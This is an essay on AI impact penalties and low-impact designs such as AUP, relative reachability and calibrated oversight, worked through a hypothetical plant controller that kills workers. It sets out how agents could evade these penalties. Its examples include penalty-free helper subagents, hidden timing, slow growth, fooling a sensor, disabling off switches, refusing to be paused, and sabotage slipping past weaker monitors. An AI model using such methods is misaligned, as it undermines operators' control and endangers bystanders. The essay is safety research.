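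Turner's *catastrophic convergence conjecture* holds that the best way to pursue an unaligned goal tends to be catastrophic, because such a goal gives an agent reason to seek power. Roughly, a goal is aligned if every optimal way of pursuing it over the long run does what people want. The conjecture follows from two narrower claims: people's long-run prospects remain fairly good as long as they control their future, and realistically, an agent takes that control away only to gain power for its own goal.

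A reader pointed out that the conjecture could mean either that most unaligned goals lead to catastrophe or that, when they do, power-seeking is the reason. Turner meant the second, and the case for AUP depends on it, since a penalty on power prevents catastrophes only if nearly all of them come from seeking power. Turner allowed for exceptions, such as a goal of harming people for its own sake, or an AI that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war. The conjecture also covers only a single capable agent, not the combined effects of many.

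There are few real cases for testing whether limiting an agent's power would protect people. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most documented examples of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a badly specified objective in a way nobody wanted, are benign. The support is therefore mostly theoretical. Turner and several coauthors tried to formalize the link between goals and power mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind, including theirs.

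Those challenges affect AUP and the conjecture differently. AUP can penalize a takeover as long as land and energy would help with its auxiliary goals, whether or not the agent wants them. The conjecture also requires that agents with ordinary goals actually seek power. If many of them don't, takeovers are less of a danger, but a penalty on power also does less to protect people, because a larger share of the remaining risk comes from other causes.

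### Killing without gaining power

One such case is the hall where the controller switched off the scrubber. This killed the workers and freed some electricity, which raised output from 98 points an hour to 100. It did not make the controller more powerful in AUP's sense, because it left the controller no better able to pursue other goals. The controller could switch the scrubber off in any hour it liked, so the extra electricity was already available to it.

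Turner could reply that ten deaths in a chemical plant are an accident and not a catastrophe, since humanity remains in control of its future. That is consistent with the conjecture, but the conjecture is about the prospects of people as a whole, so any particular person can take little assurance from it. Many people could die without contradicting it.

Limiting the agent's power is more likely to protect people from destruction that requires growth. A controller can't heat a region beyond what people survive, or cover its farmland, without first acquiring far more machinery and energy than one plant has. If a penalty on power kept the controller to its original site, it would prevent those disasters, even though waste heat is only a by-product. But poison can kill in small amounts, and an ordinary plant may already hold enough to kill everyone downwind.

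### How much does a takeover cost?

Turner imagined an ideal version of AUP that penalizes changes in the agent's power, in the everyday sense. Under this penalty, a paperclip-making agent would make its existing production more efficient rather than copy itself or build lots of factories. Turner argued that it hardly matters whether such an agent describes the outside world sensibly, because the penalty concerns its own abilities and not its physical effects. He acknowledged a gap between this ideal and any formula he could write down.

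Turner's thesis narrows the gap by showing that the AUP penalty is never smaller than the change in the agent's power. This is easy to see if power means the average value of many goals and AUP uses the same goals, because gains and losses can cancel in the change in power but not in the penalty. If the values of four goals change by 8, 6, −1 and −1, power rises by the average change, which is 3, while the penalty is the average size of the changes, ignoring their signs, which is 4.

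The result doesn't guarantee that a takeover changes power by much, because of how AUP values doing nothing. For example, a controller might be able to seize a town's land. Each of its goals, including its task, yields 1 point per step without the land and 2 with it, starting the step after the seizure. With a discount factor of 0.996, never taking the land is worth 250 points and taking it now is worth 499. If AUP compared those two totals, the increase would be almost 100 percent of the scale, and a λ above 250 would protect the town.

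But the Q-value of the no-op is calculated as if the agent does nothing for one step and then pursues the goal as well as it can. For any of these goals, the best next step is to seize the land, so doing nothing now is worth 498. The takeover therefore counts as a gain of about 1 point, or 0.2 percent of the scale, and λ has to exceed about 125,000 to prevent it.

A change that the agent can undo in a single step may bring the same penalty, so AUP with this formula could penalize the seizure of a town about as much as a brief inconvenience. That undermines the usual advice to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Turner showed that this procedure is safe if every catastrophic plan has a sufficiently larger penalty than the most disruptive plan the designers would accept, and he suggested a factor of ten, but with this formula the two penalties can be equal.

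Rollouts solve the same problem for an off switch, but they don't help the town, because its land is still there after nine idle steps. Turner proposed comparing the agent's ability to stay switched on a week after acting with its ability after a week of doing nothing. Turner thought this would penalize all the classic catastrophe scenarios, and it would if operators switched off the idle agent during that week. If they left it running, it could still take over at the end of the week, so the difference would again be small.

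Growing slowly can also reduce the total penalty for a takeover. Suppose a takeover increases the value of every goal a thousandfold, ignoring the agent's ability to grow later. Taking over in a single step would incur a penalty of 999 × λ. Growing by 1 percent at a time would take about 695 steps, each with a penalty of 0.01 × λ, for a total of about 7 × λ. The total is low because the scale grows with the agent's abilities. The later version of AUP without a scale avoids this particular problem because its small penalties add up to the size of the whole gain.

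RR offers less protection here because it counts only states that have become harder to reach. New land and machinery add nothing to the penalty, however powerful they make the agent. Without discounting, the takeover would also incur no penalty if the controller could give the land back in its original condition.

Changing RR to count gains would not help much. Reachability already counts every state the controller could bring about by its own actions, including those in which it owns the town. Without discounting, the takeover makes none of those states easier to reach unless the chance to take over would otherwise have disappeared.

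### A penalty on getting better at the task

In 2020 Turner revised AUP to address some of these problems. An agent with auxiliary goals can look for a plan that greatly increases its ability to do its own task while leaving its measured abilities unchanged. In one of his examples, the agent builds a machine that monitors its behavior and limits it to its original level of success if it ever starts to pursue the auxiliary goal. The agent can then gain any amount of power for its actual task without changing the penalty.

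The revision closes this loophole by using the task itself as the only auxiliary goal. It ignores the reward the agent collects at once, counts only increases in what the agent can earn later, and divides by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step:

penalty = λ × max(V after the action − V after the no-op, 0) / (V now − Q of the no-op)

V is the most task reward the agent could expect to earn from a given state onward. Turner changed the scale because he suspected the old one would make the penalty fade as agents became more capable. Even locking a superintelligent system in a box barely lowers what it could eventually achieve, so its measured power may hardly change unless somebody switches it off. He also thought an agent could go from 50 to 90 percent of the maximum performance by being more useful, but that going from 90 to 99 percent would probably involve taking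 power from people. The second step is much smaller as a share of what the agent could already do.

For the town, V is 500 after the takeover and 499 after the no-op. The denominator is also about 1, so the whole penalty is about λ. A λ of roughly 250 is again enough, which is a large improvement over 125,000.

However, the revision leaves the workers in the chemical plant worse off. The 2 extra points from switching off the scrubber arrive at once, and the formula ignores immediate reward. The controller's later prospects stay the same because it could have switched the scrubber off at any time. The penalty for gassing the hall is therefore zero for any λ. Turner noted, crediting the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, that the revision is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab as much immediate reward as possible. The original AUP would have subtracted something for the foul air.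 The revised penalty drops the other auxiliary goals, so it relies entirely on the conjecture that indifferent agents do serious harm by gaining power.

### A helper without a penalty

Both versions measure the abilities of a single agent. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had proposed low-impact designs himself, asked what would happen if that agent built a *subagent*, a helper that pursues the same task but has no penalty. He collected his objections in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

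With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent can stop acting once the helper is running. Doing nothing incurs no penalty by definition, and the helper can cover the farmland or switch off the scrubber on the agent's behalf. If the agent does act, the helper can keep the agent's measured abilities the same as if it had done nothing. In the example in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, the helper would take apart what it has built if the agent ever asked. The agent never asks, but because it could, the offer counts toward its abilities and lets the helper control the penalty.

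Armstrong worked out when a helper can cancel the penalty in this way:

| What the penalty discourages | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from a baseline state, whoever causes them | The helper can cancel it | The helper can't cancel it |
| Losing abilities | The helper can cancel it | The helper can't cancel it |
| Gaining abilities | The helper can cancel it | The helper can mostly cancel it |

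Under the inaction baseline, a helper can get around a penalty for gaining abilities but not a penalty for losing them. The helper can restrict the agent and use a new ability itself, but it can't fake the agent's keeping an ability it already has. The power argument relies on AUP's penalty for gains, which a helper undermines under both baselines. RR with an inaction baseline resists helpers, but it doesn't penalize gains in power.

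A powerful helper makes the agent better able to do its task, which Turner's revised formula was meant to penalize. He argued that an agent can't secretly become better at its own task when the penalty measures exactly that. Armstrong answered that the agent can hide the gain by controlling when the helper starts work. Suppose the helper takes N steps to build. The agent programs the helper so that if it is ready on time, it restrains the agent for one step and then works on the task. If the agent pauses during construction and the helper is ready one step late, the helper skips the restraint and starts work at once. The useful work begins at the same moment in both cases, so pausing is worth as much as continuing, and no single step of construction registers as a gain.

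It is less clear how much such promises would hamper the helper. A helper that must keep the agent's auxiliary values balanced forever has to spend some effort on this and may have to leave certain things alone. But nobody has shown that this constraint would incidentally protect people, and a promise the agent never calls on may require almost nothing of the helper.

Turner accepted the core of the objection, that an agent can defeat AUP if it can arbitrarily restrict its own future actions. He didn't think this doomed the approach, because critics had declared AUP unworkable several times and each time a design change had solved the problem. He conceded that none of his other improvements had solved the subagent problem, and that this was some, though not strong, evidence that it was difficult.

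Two years later, in his thesis, Turner did not claim to have a method that reliably prevents an AI from seeking power. He also left open when one agent gains power at the expense of others. This matters for bystanders because a penalty on the agent's power protects them only where its gains would have come at their expense.

Turner has since criticized a more basic assumption in this work. In notices added to several of his posts on impact, he calls it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. He argues that reward during training works more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the system. It shapes the circuits the system ends up with, which need not aim at reward.

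If he is right, subtracting a penalty from a neural network's reward during training may encourage cautious habits, but it won't necessarily give the network the goal of keeping its power low. Results about the best possible policy would then be weak evidence about the policy that training produces. The criticism matters less for the hypothetical optimizer in the chemical plant, which searches explicitly for the settings with the highest score.

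### Agents that accept being switched off

Limiting power would also help people if it kept the agent under their control, since they could stop it after the first sign of harm. The best evidence for this comes from Correction, a gridworld in which Turner and colleagues tested whether agents would let themselves be shut down. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch, and a yellow light warns it one step before the shutdown. The agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible result is that it leaves the switch alone and fails at its task.

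| Agent | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Disables the switch | Shutdown would cost it the reward |
| RR | Disables the switch | Staying on makes no state harder to reach |
| AUP that counts only losses | Disables the switch | Staying on lowers the value of no goal |
| AUP with the starting state baseline | Disables the switch | The agent is still on in the state used for comparison |
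| AUP without rollouts | Disables the switch | It compares its action with a single idle step, before the shutdown |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Accepts shutdown | The comparison includes the shutdown, and gains count |
| AUP with the stepwise baseline and rollouts | Accepts shutdown | The comparison includes the shutdown, and gains count |

Krakovna and colleagues' results with the inaction baseline fit this pattern. An agent accepts shutdown only if its penalty counts gains and it compares the outcome of its action with a future in which the shutdown has happened. The AUP agent without rollouts left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, where it never finishes any task. When Turner tested his revised formula in the same gridworld, the agent resisted shutdown only when λ was 0.125 or less.

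This property is valuable to people near a dangerous machine, but it protects them only if the operators notice the danger in time and are still alive to press the button. Slow heating of a region would give the operators months to act, while the gas in the production hall would give them minutes and might kill them first.

### Fear of the off switch

Turner also saw a way for an agent that accepts shutdown to avoid harm in advance. Operators who dislike what the agent is doing can switch it off, and it can then pursue none of its auxiliary goals. An action likely to provoke a shutdown therefore carries a high penalty. This gives the agent a reason to behave in ways its operators approve of, although nobody has programmed their values into it. Turner called this "value awareness via approval".

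An agent without any penalty also loses reward when it is shut down, but its natural way to prevent that is to disable the off switch. AUP penalizes disabling the switch, so behaving well becomes the better way to avoid being shut down.

The small plant with a filter and no person in the model shows how strong the effect can be. Venting a poison that the filter can clear has an AUP ratio of 0.10. If the controller predicts a 50 percent chance that someone will switch it off one step after it vents, the value of the clean-air goal falls from 10 to 5.05 and that of the foul-air goal from 8.1 to 4.5, so the ratio rises to 0.47. At a λ of 0.67, any predicted chance of shutdown above about 16 percent deters the controller from venting for a gain of 0.1, without counting the task reward it would also lose in a shutdown.

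Rohin Shah, who discussed the idea with Turner in 2018, liked it but thought it captured only some of what people want. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, the agent could know that people wanted it to intervene and still have no incentive to do so. He also observed that AUP becomes less value-agnostic the more it depends on approval. This relates to his broader doubt that any impact measure can be value-agnostic, safe and useful at once.

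The mechanism fails for an agent with no concept of people, because it can't expect them to object. Its model may leave out shutdowns entirely, or treat them as random events that are equally likely whether the controller vents or does nothing. Either way, venting adds no predicted risk of shutdown, so the extra penalty in the example disappears and the ratio returns to roughly 0.10.

Even without a concept of people, the controller could learn that shutdowns tend to follow foul air if its records showed this pattern. It would then avoid foul air much as it avoids anything else that stops production. But operators would need to have shut it down for fouling the air before, and what it learned wouldn't apply to a lethal change they had never reacted to. If they had only ever responded to gas, the controller would have no basis for predicting a shutdown for overheating the hall.

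### People as obstacles

An agent may also represent people only as things that get in its way. AUP then penalizes removing them because doing so widens the agent's options. The protection is strongest for someone who is about to switch the agent off. Killing the operator would preserve the agent's ability to pursue nearly every goal, which it would lose by waiting. With rollouts, AUP counts almost all of this difference, so it protects the operator for the same reason it protects the off switch.

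People who use up space or electricity get much less protection, because the agent can usually remove them later. The AUP penalty for killing the workers whose quarters share the plant's generator falls from 60 percent of the scale to about 4 percent if the controller could vent just as well in the next step. Turner's revised formula protects them much better when spare power is the controller's task, because it penalizes killing them by slightly more than the full λ.

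RR does not count any increase in the controller's options. If its model records that the obstacle was alive and is now dead, RR penalizes the loss of states that can no longer be reached, as it would for a broken vase. A cruder model might record only whether a lane through the hall is blocked. The controller could then kill the worker standing in the lane and receive an undiscounted RR penalty of zero, because it can always block the lane again by parking a cart there.

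## Can the gap be closed without putting people back into the model?

Rohin Shah doubts that any impact measure can at once be objective (independent of what people value), safe (ruling out every catastrophic plan) and useful (letting the system still do worthwhile work). Getting two of the three can be trivial. If a task earns at most 1 point, a 2-point penalty for any action is objective and safe, but the agent will never act. Having no penalty is objective and useful, but not safe.

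Shah said in 2018 that he believed this but had not proved it. He wanted anyone proposing an impact measure to explain why the argument fails for their measure. By March 2019 he was describing a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two properties. He gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. If people had cared intensely about staying better than machines at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, and a measure that ignores values would have had no basis for penalizing it.

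Turner replied that people's goals are not like that. A machine that wins at Go can leave people able to beat it later, even if only by switching it off, while a catastrophe destroys their ability to achieve many different goals. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with little objective impact and said he had yet to see one. He also thought that people easily conclude something is impossible because they don't see how to do it.

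The poisoned hall comes close to what Turner asked for, because the penalty for the deaths can be as small as the penalty for a harmless fog. The same calculation would apply to a whole city if the model described its air as either clean or foul.

Krakovna said on AXRP in 2021 that she largely agreed with Shah, but she didn't think an impact measure needed to be value-agnostic. Designers could include human preferences in how they describe states or weight different options. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching a system human values outright, but a separate term for low impact might make the reward easier for people to interpret.

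If she is right, some knowledge of people is needed. It could stay with the designers, be built into the penalty's formula, or be part of what the agent knows. Only the last option puts people back into the agent's model.

### Why physical size is a poor guide

Stuart Armstrong's bucket of water example shows why some knowledge of people seems necessary. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water is in its way. The robot can cross fastest by kicking the bucket into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts than the pool.

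The splash is the same in every case, but whether the robot can undo it depends on what people want from the water. If they just need a bucketful, the robot can dip the bucket back in. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the balance is a lot of work. If the bucket held the last bathwater of somebody's dead husband, nothing will bring it back.

Turner answered that AUP does not depend on literal reversibility, and that a farsighted robot would walk around the bucket. Armstrong agreed that this works here, but pointed out that the robot must sometimes kick it. Almost any action does irreparable harm according to some possible goal, so a robot that avoided all such harm would do nothing. Only human preferences determine which buckets it may kick.

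Another participant in the discussion suggested having the robot look further ahead. If the wrong salt balance would make a nuclear reactor explode, the robot could avoid the bucket because it predicts the explosion, without knowing what anyone thinks of the water. This helps when a small change leads to a large one, but not with the bathwater, and it may not protect the workers in the hall, whose deaths release no energy and may change little else in an automated plant.

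On AXRP, Daniel Filan compared two ways of changing the weather. In one, a butterfly flaps its wings, and a year later the weather all over the Earth is different. In the other, someone steers a hurricane into an important city. Both change the weather enormously, but only the hurricane seems like a side effect worth penalizing.

Predictability accounts for part of the difference. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes counting only predictable changes. In its example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and ends up choosing a different candidate, who wins. Nobody could have foreseen this, so it shouldn't count against the AI. This rule penalizes the hurricane but not the butterfly. However, it would also penalize steering a hurricane away from the city and out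 over an empty ocean.

Arbital's *Safe impact measure*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a more hopeful possibility. Limiting a simpler quantity, roughly the change to every process worth modeling on a large scale, may put an upper limit on changes to everything people care about. According to the entry, we can easily imagine that if aliens with very different minds worked on the same problem, their solution would seem safe to us too.

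Nobody has found such a quantity. Counting the particles an action affects would not work, because every action affects practically everything. Even a one-gram weight on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ meters per second squared. The limit would also have to cover processes on the scale of a human body, and aliens who did not breathe might leave the oxygen in a room off their list.

Armstrong concluded that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. This is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to keep people alive, because even people who disagree about bathwater all need air.

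### Tracking billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein's best-known proposal uses a long list of physical and economic facts. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think restraining a superintelligent system would take millions or billions of such variables. The AI estimates how each would turn out with and without its activity, so nobody has to measure them all.

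The baseline is a world in which the AI was never switched on. To make that world a real possibility, the start signal passes through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Each possible combination w of values for the variables then has two probabilities, and the penalty is

R = largest value over all w of |P(w if the AI is on) − P(w if the AI is off)|

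The AI maximizes u − μR, where u is its task score, R is the impact penalty and μ is the penalty's weight. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u, because otherwise a high enough task score could outweigh any penalty, however large.

When the list of variables is long, taking the largest difference can make R tiny even if the AI has certainly changed one of them. Suppose one variable records whether the hall's air is clean, and twenty others are as unpredictable as coin tosses. If the AI stays off, the air is clean and each of about a million combinations has a probability of about one in a million. If the AI fouls the air, those combinations become impossible and a million others take their place. No single probability has changed by more than about one in a million, so R is about 0.000001. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula, and adding up the differences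 over all combinations would avoid this problem.

Even then, the list is better at detecting a takeover than a death. The air pressure in Dhaka, for example, would stay the same if a trace of poison killed everyone in the city. *Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of a one-degree rise in the temperature of Venus. A designer worried about side effects would hardly care, and would gladly accept the change in return for a cure for cancer, but one who wants low impact would treat it as a disaster, because only an immensely powerful AI could warm another planet. Human survival belongs on the side-effect list, and somebody has to put it there.

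The designers need to know little about people to write the takeover list, and the agent needs to know nothing about them. The main drawback is that the AI becomes less useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no weight μ at which the AI is both useful and safe. News that it had done anything could spread and affect economic policy or the future development of AI, so its only choices might be to do nothing or to have a large impact.

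"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" suggests exempting the effects that designers want from the penalty. One version exempts the AI's message to its operators. Another uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each AI calculates one of the two coordinates and is penalized only for its impact in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses even if the AI gives the right coordinate, so giving it has little impact. In reality both AIs are on, and the laser hits. The plan fails if the AIs can move around and notice each other.

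Exemptions of this kind make the AI useful again, but the penalty no longer protects people from whatever is exempt. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the AI's message could still be very dangerous. A plant could exempt its product in the same way, but the penalty would then not protect people from the product.

### Limits on air, heat and water

Designers could instead specify the conditions a human body needs and require the agent to maintain them. In the chemical plant, they might install an instrument that rates the air in the hall from 0 to 100, where anything below 60 is unsafe to breathe. The controller's model contains this rating and the rule that it must stay at 60 or above, but nothing about lungs or workers. The designers use their knowledge about people only to choose the instrument and the threshold of 60.

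The table compares this rule with the AUP ratios for the two-state plant, where the air is either clean or foul. The ratings are invented. The last row covers a poison that the instrument cannot detect and the model's description of the air does not include.

| What the controller vents | Air rating | The person | AUP ratio | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison that the filter can clear | 5 | Dies | 0.10 | Forbidden |
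| Fog that the filter can clear | 95 | Lives | 0.10 | Allowed |
| Permanent poison | 5 | Dies | 0.55 | Forbidden |
| Permanent fog | 95 | Lives | 0.55 | Allowed |
| Undetected poison | 95 | Dies | 0 | Allowed |

The limit gives the right answer in four of the five cases, while AUP doesn't distinguish poison from fog in any of them. The limit applies to the air people are breathing now, so the controller's ability to clean it later doesn't matter, and a better filter no longer reduces the penalty for poisoning.

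The designers can enforce the limit in two ways. They can discard every plan that takes the rating below 60, so no reward is large enough to justify one. Or they can subtract points for each hour below 60, but a valuable enough shortcut could then outweigh the penalty.

The same number would have much less effect as an auxiliary goal for AUP, because it would work like the clean-air goal in the small plant. If it is the only goal and λ is 0.67, the penalty for venting is 0.06, which is less than the gain of 0.1. The controller could then leave the filter off for good with no further penalty.

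Weighting states doesn't solve this either, because undiscounted RR is zero for any choice of weights as long as the filter works. To protect people missing from the model, the designers need to penalize bad air itself, not the loss of the ability to restore good air.

A limit also avoids some of the trouble with baselines. Even if a reactor would poison the hall when left alone, the controller still has to keep the air safe. If someone else's valve leaks, an hourly charge gives the controller a reason to close it. But the same charge could lead it to interfere with the workers, for example by cutting the power to their tools if their welding fumes lower the rating.

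Much depends on how the designers define the number. If they constrain the hourly average, the controller can hold the rating at 0 for three minutes and at 100 for the other 57. The average is then 95, but people may have suffocated. If they constrain the reading of one sensor, the easiest solution may be a fan that blows fresh air over it. The controller can find that solution through a thorough search, without any understanding of people.

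The undetected poison is the hardest case. The designers could add every known poison to the instrument's list, but they would miss any they hadn't thought of. Or they could require the air to keep its normal composition, which would rule out any foreign gas the controller can detect. That rule is safer, but it also forbids the harmless fog. Somebody has to know what each gas does to a human body in order to allow the fog and forbid an unfamiliar poison. This is a small version of Shah's conflict, and it seems manageable in a single hall because designers can often do without fog.

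Outside the plant, similar limits could cover the wet-bulb temperature and the purity of the water supply. A heat limit would apply for as long as the heat lasted, even if the agent could switch its machines off at any time. Covered farmland is harder to guard against, because people could starve under a complete set of limits on air, heat and water unless the designers also thought of food, including harvests, transport and storage. The list of what people need is much shorter than the list of things that could kill them, but the designers still have to complete it.

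### Inferring what people want from the state of the world

An agent might be able to work out parts of that list itself. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns the example of the room full of unbroken vases into a working method.

The method imagines a person, Alice, who acted in the environment before the robot arrived. For each set of preferences she might have had, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the past actions that could have led to the present state:

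P(present state, given preferences) = sum over possible pasts of P(that past, given preferences)

The method then looks for the preferences that make the present state most likely. It assumes that Alice usually picks an action that is much better for her than the others, but chooses almost at random when the difference is small. The robot maximizes a combination of the preferences it has inferred and the reward it was given.

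Suppose Alice has walked ten times through a room with a vase in it. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had an even chance of breaking it each time. If she did care, she would never have broken it. The vase is therefore 1,024 times as likely to be intact if she cares as if she doesn't.

Shah and colleagues tested this in small gridworlds, comparing it with an agent that had only the stated reward and an agent with undiscounted RR. The table shows whether each agent behaved as intended when the robot knew where Alice had started.

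| Test | Stated reward only | RR | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the robot's way | No | Yes | Yes |
| A toy train moves on its own and breaks if stepped on | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples need harvesting, but the stated reward is zero | No | No | Yes |
| The train needs a battery, and the reward mentions the train | Yes | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
| The train needs a battery, and the reward doesn't mention it | No | No | Yes |
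| A vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken | No | Yes | No |

The battery tests show that the method can tell a welcome side effect from an unwelcome one, which an impact penalty alone cannot do. Using up a battery is irreversible, so RR discourages it. The inferring robot sees that a battery is missing and the train is running, and concludes that Alice wants the train to run.

In the last test, Alice never had an occasion to break the vase, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. When the robot was unsure where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have taken her past the vase and left the vase alone.

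The same weakness matters a great deal for habitats. Shah and colleagues point out that people prefer an atmosphere with oxygen but didn't put the oxygen there. It would be there whatever Alice wanted, so the method would not infer that anyone wants it. Shah and colleagues considered this a minor problem for household robots, but one that could become important for more capable systems.

In the chemical plant, the method could learn that clean air in the hall is worth keeping, because people installed and ran a scrubber. It would learn nothing about the value of the oxygen, because no one had worked to preserve it. RR would still penalize a permanent loss of oxygen, provided that the model records oxygen. Combining the two methods might cover more than either alone.

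However, this remedy puts people back into the model. The agent has to represent what Alice can do, how far ahead she plans and how she chooses, the kind of information Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot the exact rules of the environment and a hand-written list of features, such as the number of broken vases. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones. They reproduced particular skills in simulated robots from a single state, which is still far from working out what keeps a population alive.

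Inferring preferences also makes the robot less useful. The inferred preferences usually favor keeping things as they are, while the task usually requires some change, so the designers again have to choose how much weight to give each. The robot may also carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice asked for.

### Rewarding the agent for what happens to others

RR and AUP count the options of the agent, although the point is to protect someone else's. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' prospects to the reward directly. Their simplest version gives the acting agent an extra reward when it finishes:

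extra reward = γ × α × average over possible value functions V of V(final state)

Each *value function* V gives the total reward another agent could expect to collect from a given state. The average weights each function by how likely it is, and the *caring coefficient* α determines how much others count. The acting agent doesn't need to know who the others are or how many there are. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues include passive processes, such as the climate and waterways, among those it should consider.

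They tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents must each build a box in a factory with only one key. In this experiment the two act at the same time, so the caring agent receives a share of the other's reward at every step. All rewards are negative because each step is penalized.

| Caring coefficient α | What the caring agent does | Its reward | The other agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
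| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key before leaving | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

A tiny amount of concern is enough to prevent most of the harm, because the caring agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90. Similarly, keeping the plant's scrubber on means giving up 2 points out of 100, so a penalty with a very low weight could protect the workers if it counted their lives at all accurately.

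More concern for one agent can leave another worse off. In another example, one agent owns a garden on the shortest path to an exit. When the acting agent cares a little about the owner, it walks around the garden. When it cares ten times as much, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way around too.

For the plant, the designers could supply a value function that is high when the air is clean and low when it is foul, without telling the controller whose it is. But the controller could vent poison, clear the air with the filter and then finish. Because the air is clean in the final state, the controller would get the same extra reward as if nobody had died. The version that counts every step would penalize the foul air while it lasted, but not the loss of the years the workers would otherwise have lived.

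Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not settle where a realistic set of value functions would come from, but they suggest observation, simulation or asking many people. They warn that an agent with the wrong set may do harm while its designers believe it is helping. They also note that someone could use the caring coefficient to make an agent reduce other people's welfare on purpose.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also objects that AUP protects the agent's own options. It goes further by limiting harm to the recipient before considering any other objective, so the agent can pursue other objectives only through actions that the limit allows. The habitability limit has the same structure when the designers discard unsafe plans outright, except that it represents the recipient only implicitly, through a number.

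*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes human power the objective itself. The robot starts with no outside reward for a task. It estimates how well each person could achieve each of many possible goals, combines these estimates into a measure of that person's power, and combines the results across people and over time. Death presumably reduces a person's power to zero, so it counts as a loss even if it makes the robot's work easier.

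*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) examines a similar design in simple situations and a gridworld experiment. The system tends to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before causing irreversible change. It may also manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to be paused if that increases total human power. The paper leaves open whether such behavior is undesirable and calls for tests in large, safety-critical settings with real people.

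This is close to what a bystander would want from a penalty, but only for people on the robot's list. The robot needs a model of how each person behaves, and according to the 2025 paper, errors in training that model could lead to wishful thinking. The penalty doesn't account for the power of anyone missing from the list, so designs of this kind don't close the gap for unmodeled people, though they give designers a strong reason to include everyone.

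### Two recent extensions of AUP

Some recent work keeps AUP's comparison of an action with a cautious alternative but adds other safeguards. Nayebi makes the penalty one of five separate objectives with a strict order of priority. The others are deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth and doing the task. Nayebi proves that a higher-priority objective always takes precedence, even when the agent's estimates are somewhat inaccurate. The task reward is also capped, so the agent can't sacrifice safety for a very high reward.

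The design requires any helpers the agent builds to obey shutdown commands too, a direct response to the kind of subagent Armstrong described. Nayebi argues for keeping the list of values short, because his earlier results suggest that alignment becomes intractable with too many objectives. This counts against writing billions of variables into the reward, though perhaps not against a few limits on air, heat and water.

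The proofs concern the order of the objectives, but the agent still has to learn an accurate version of each one, which Nayebi regards as the main remaining problem. If the auxiliary functions in the low-impact objective don't distinguish a living worker from a dead one, giving that objective a high priority won't help the worker. The design does include people through deference and truthfulness, but it treats them as operators who give commands and leaves out their physical needs, such as air.

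*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* identifies three limits of the original AUP. Designers have to compute the best possible value of every auxiliary goal, they have no principled way to choose λ, and they get no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. The paper's method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller AI model, a simple rule or anything else that produces a number. For each action a, the penalty is

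penalty(a) = sum over overseers of |score of a − score of the cautious action|

After every step, the method adjusts λ according to what happened:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss is between 0 and 1, the target is the rate of harm the designers are willing to accept, and η (eta) controls the size of the adjustments. With a target of 5 percent and an η of 0.3, one full violation raises λ by 0.285, and 19 steps without a violation bring it back down. The paper proves that the average loss then approaches the target or falls below it, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

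The authors tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which human annotators marked unethical actions. One language model chose the actions, and five smaller ones scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. These results for one of the two games are averages over ten runs of 100 steps each.

| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
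| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

A moderate target did not reduce the agent's reward in this game, while the strictest one reduced it by more than a quarter. In a separate test on 300 programming tasks, ten weaker overseers reviewed a stronger agent that sometimes had instructions to sabotage its work. With a target of 10 percent, harmful work got through on 9.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 55 percent without the penalty. The share of tasks solved fell from 29 to 15.3 percent.

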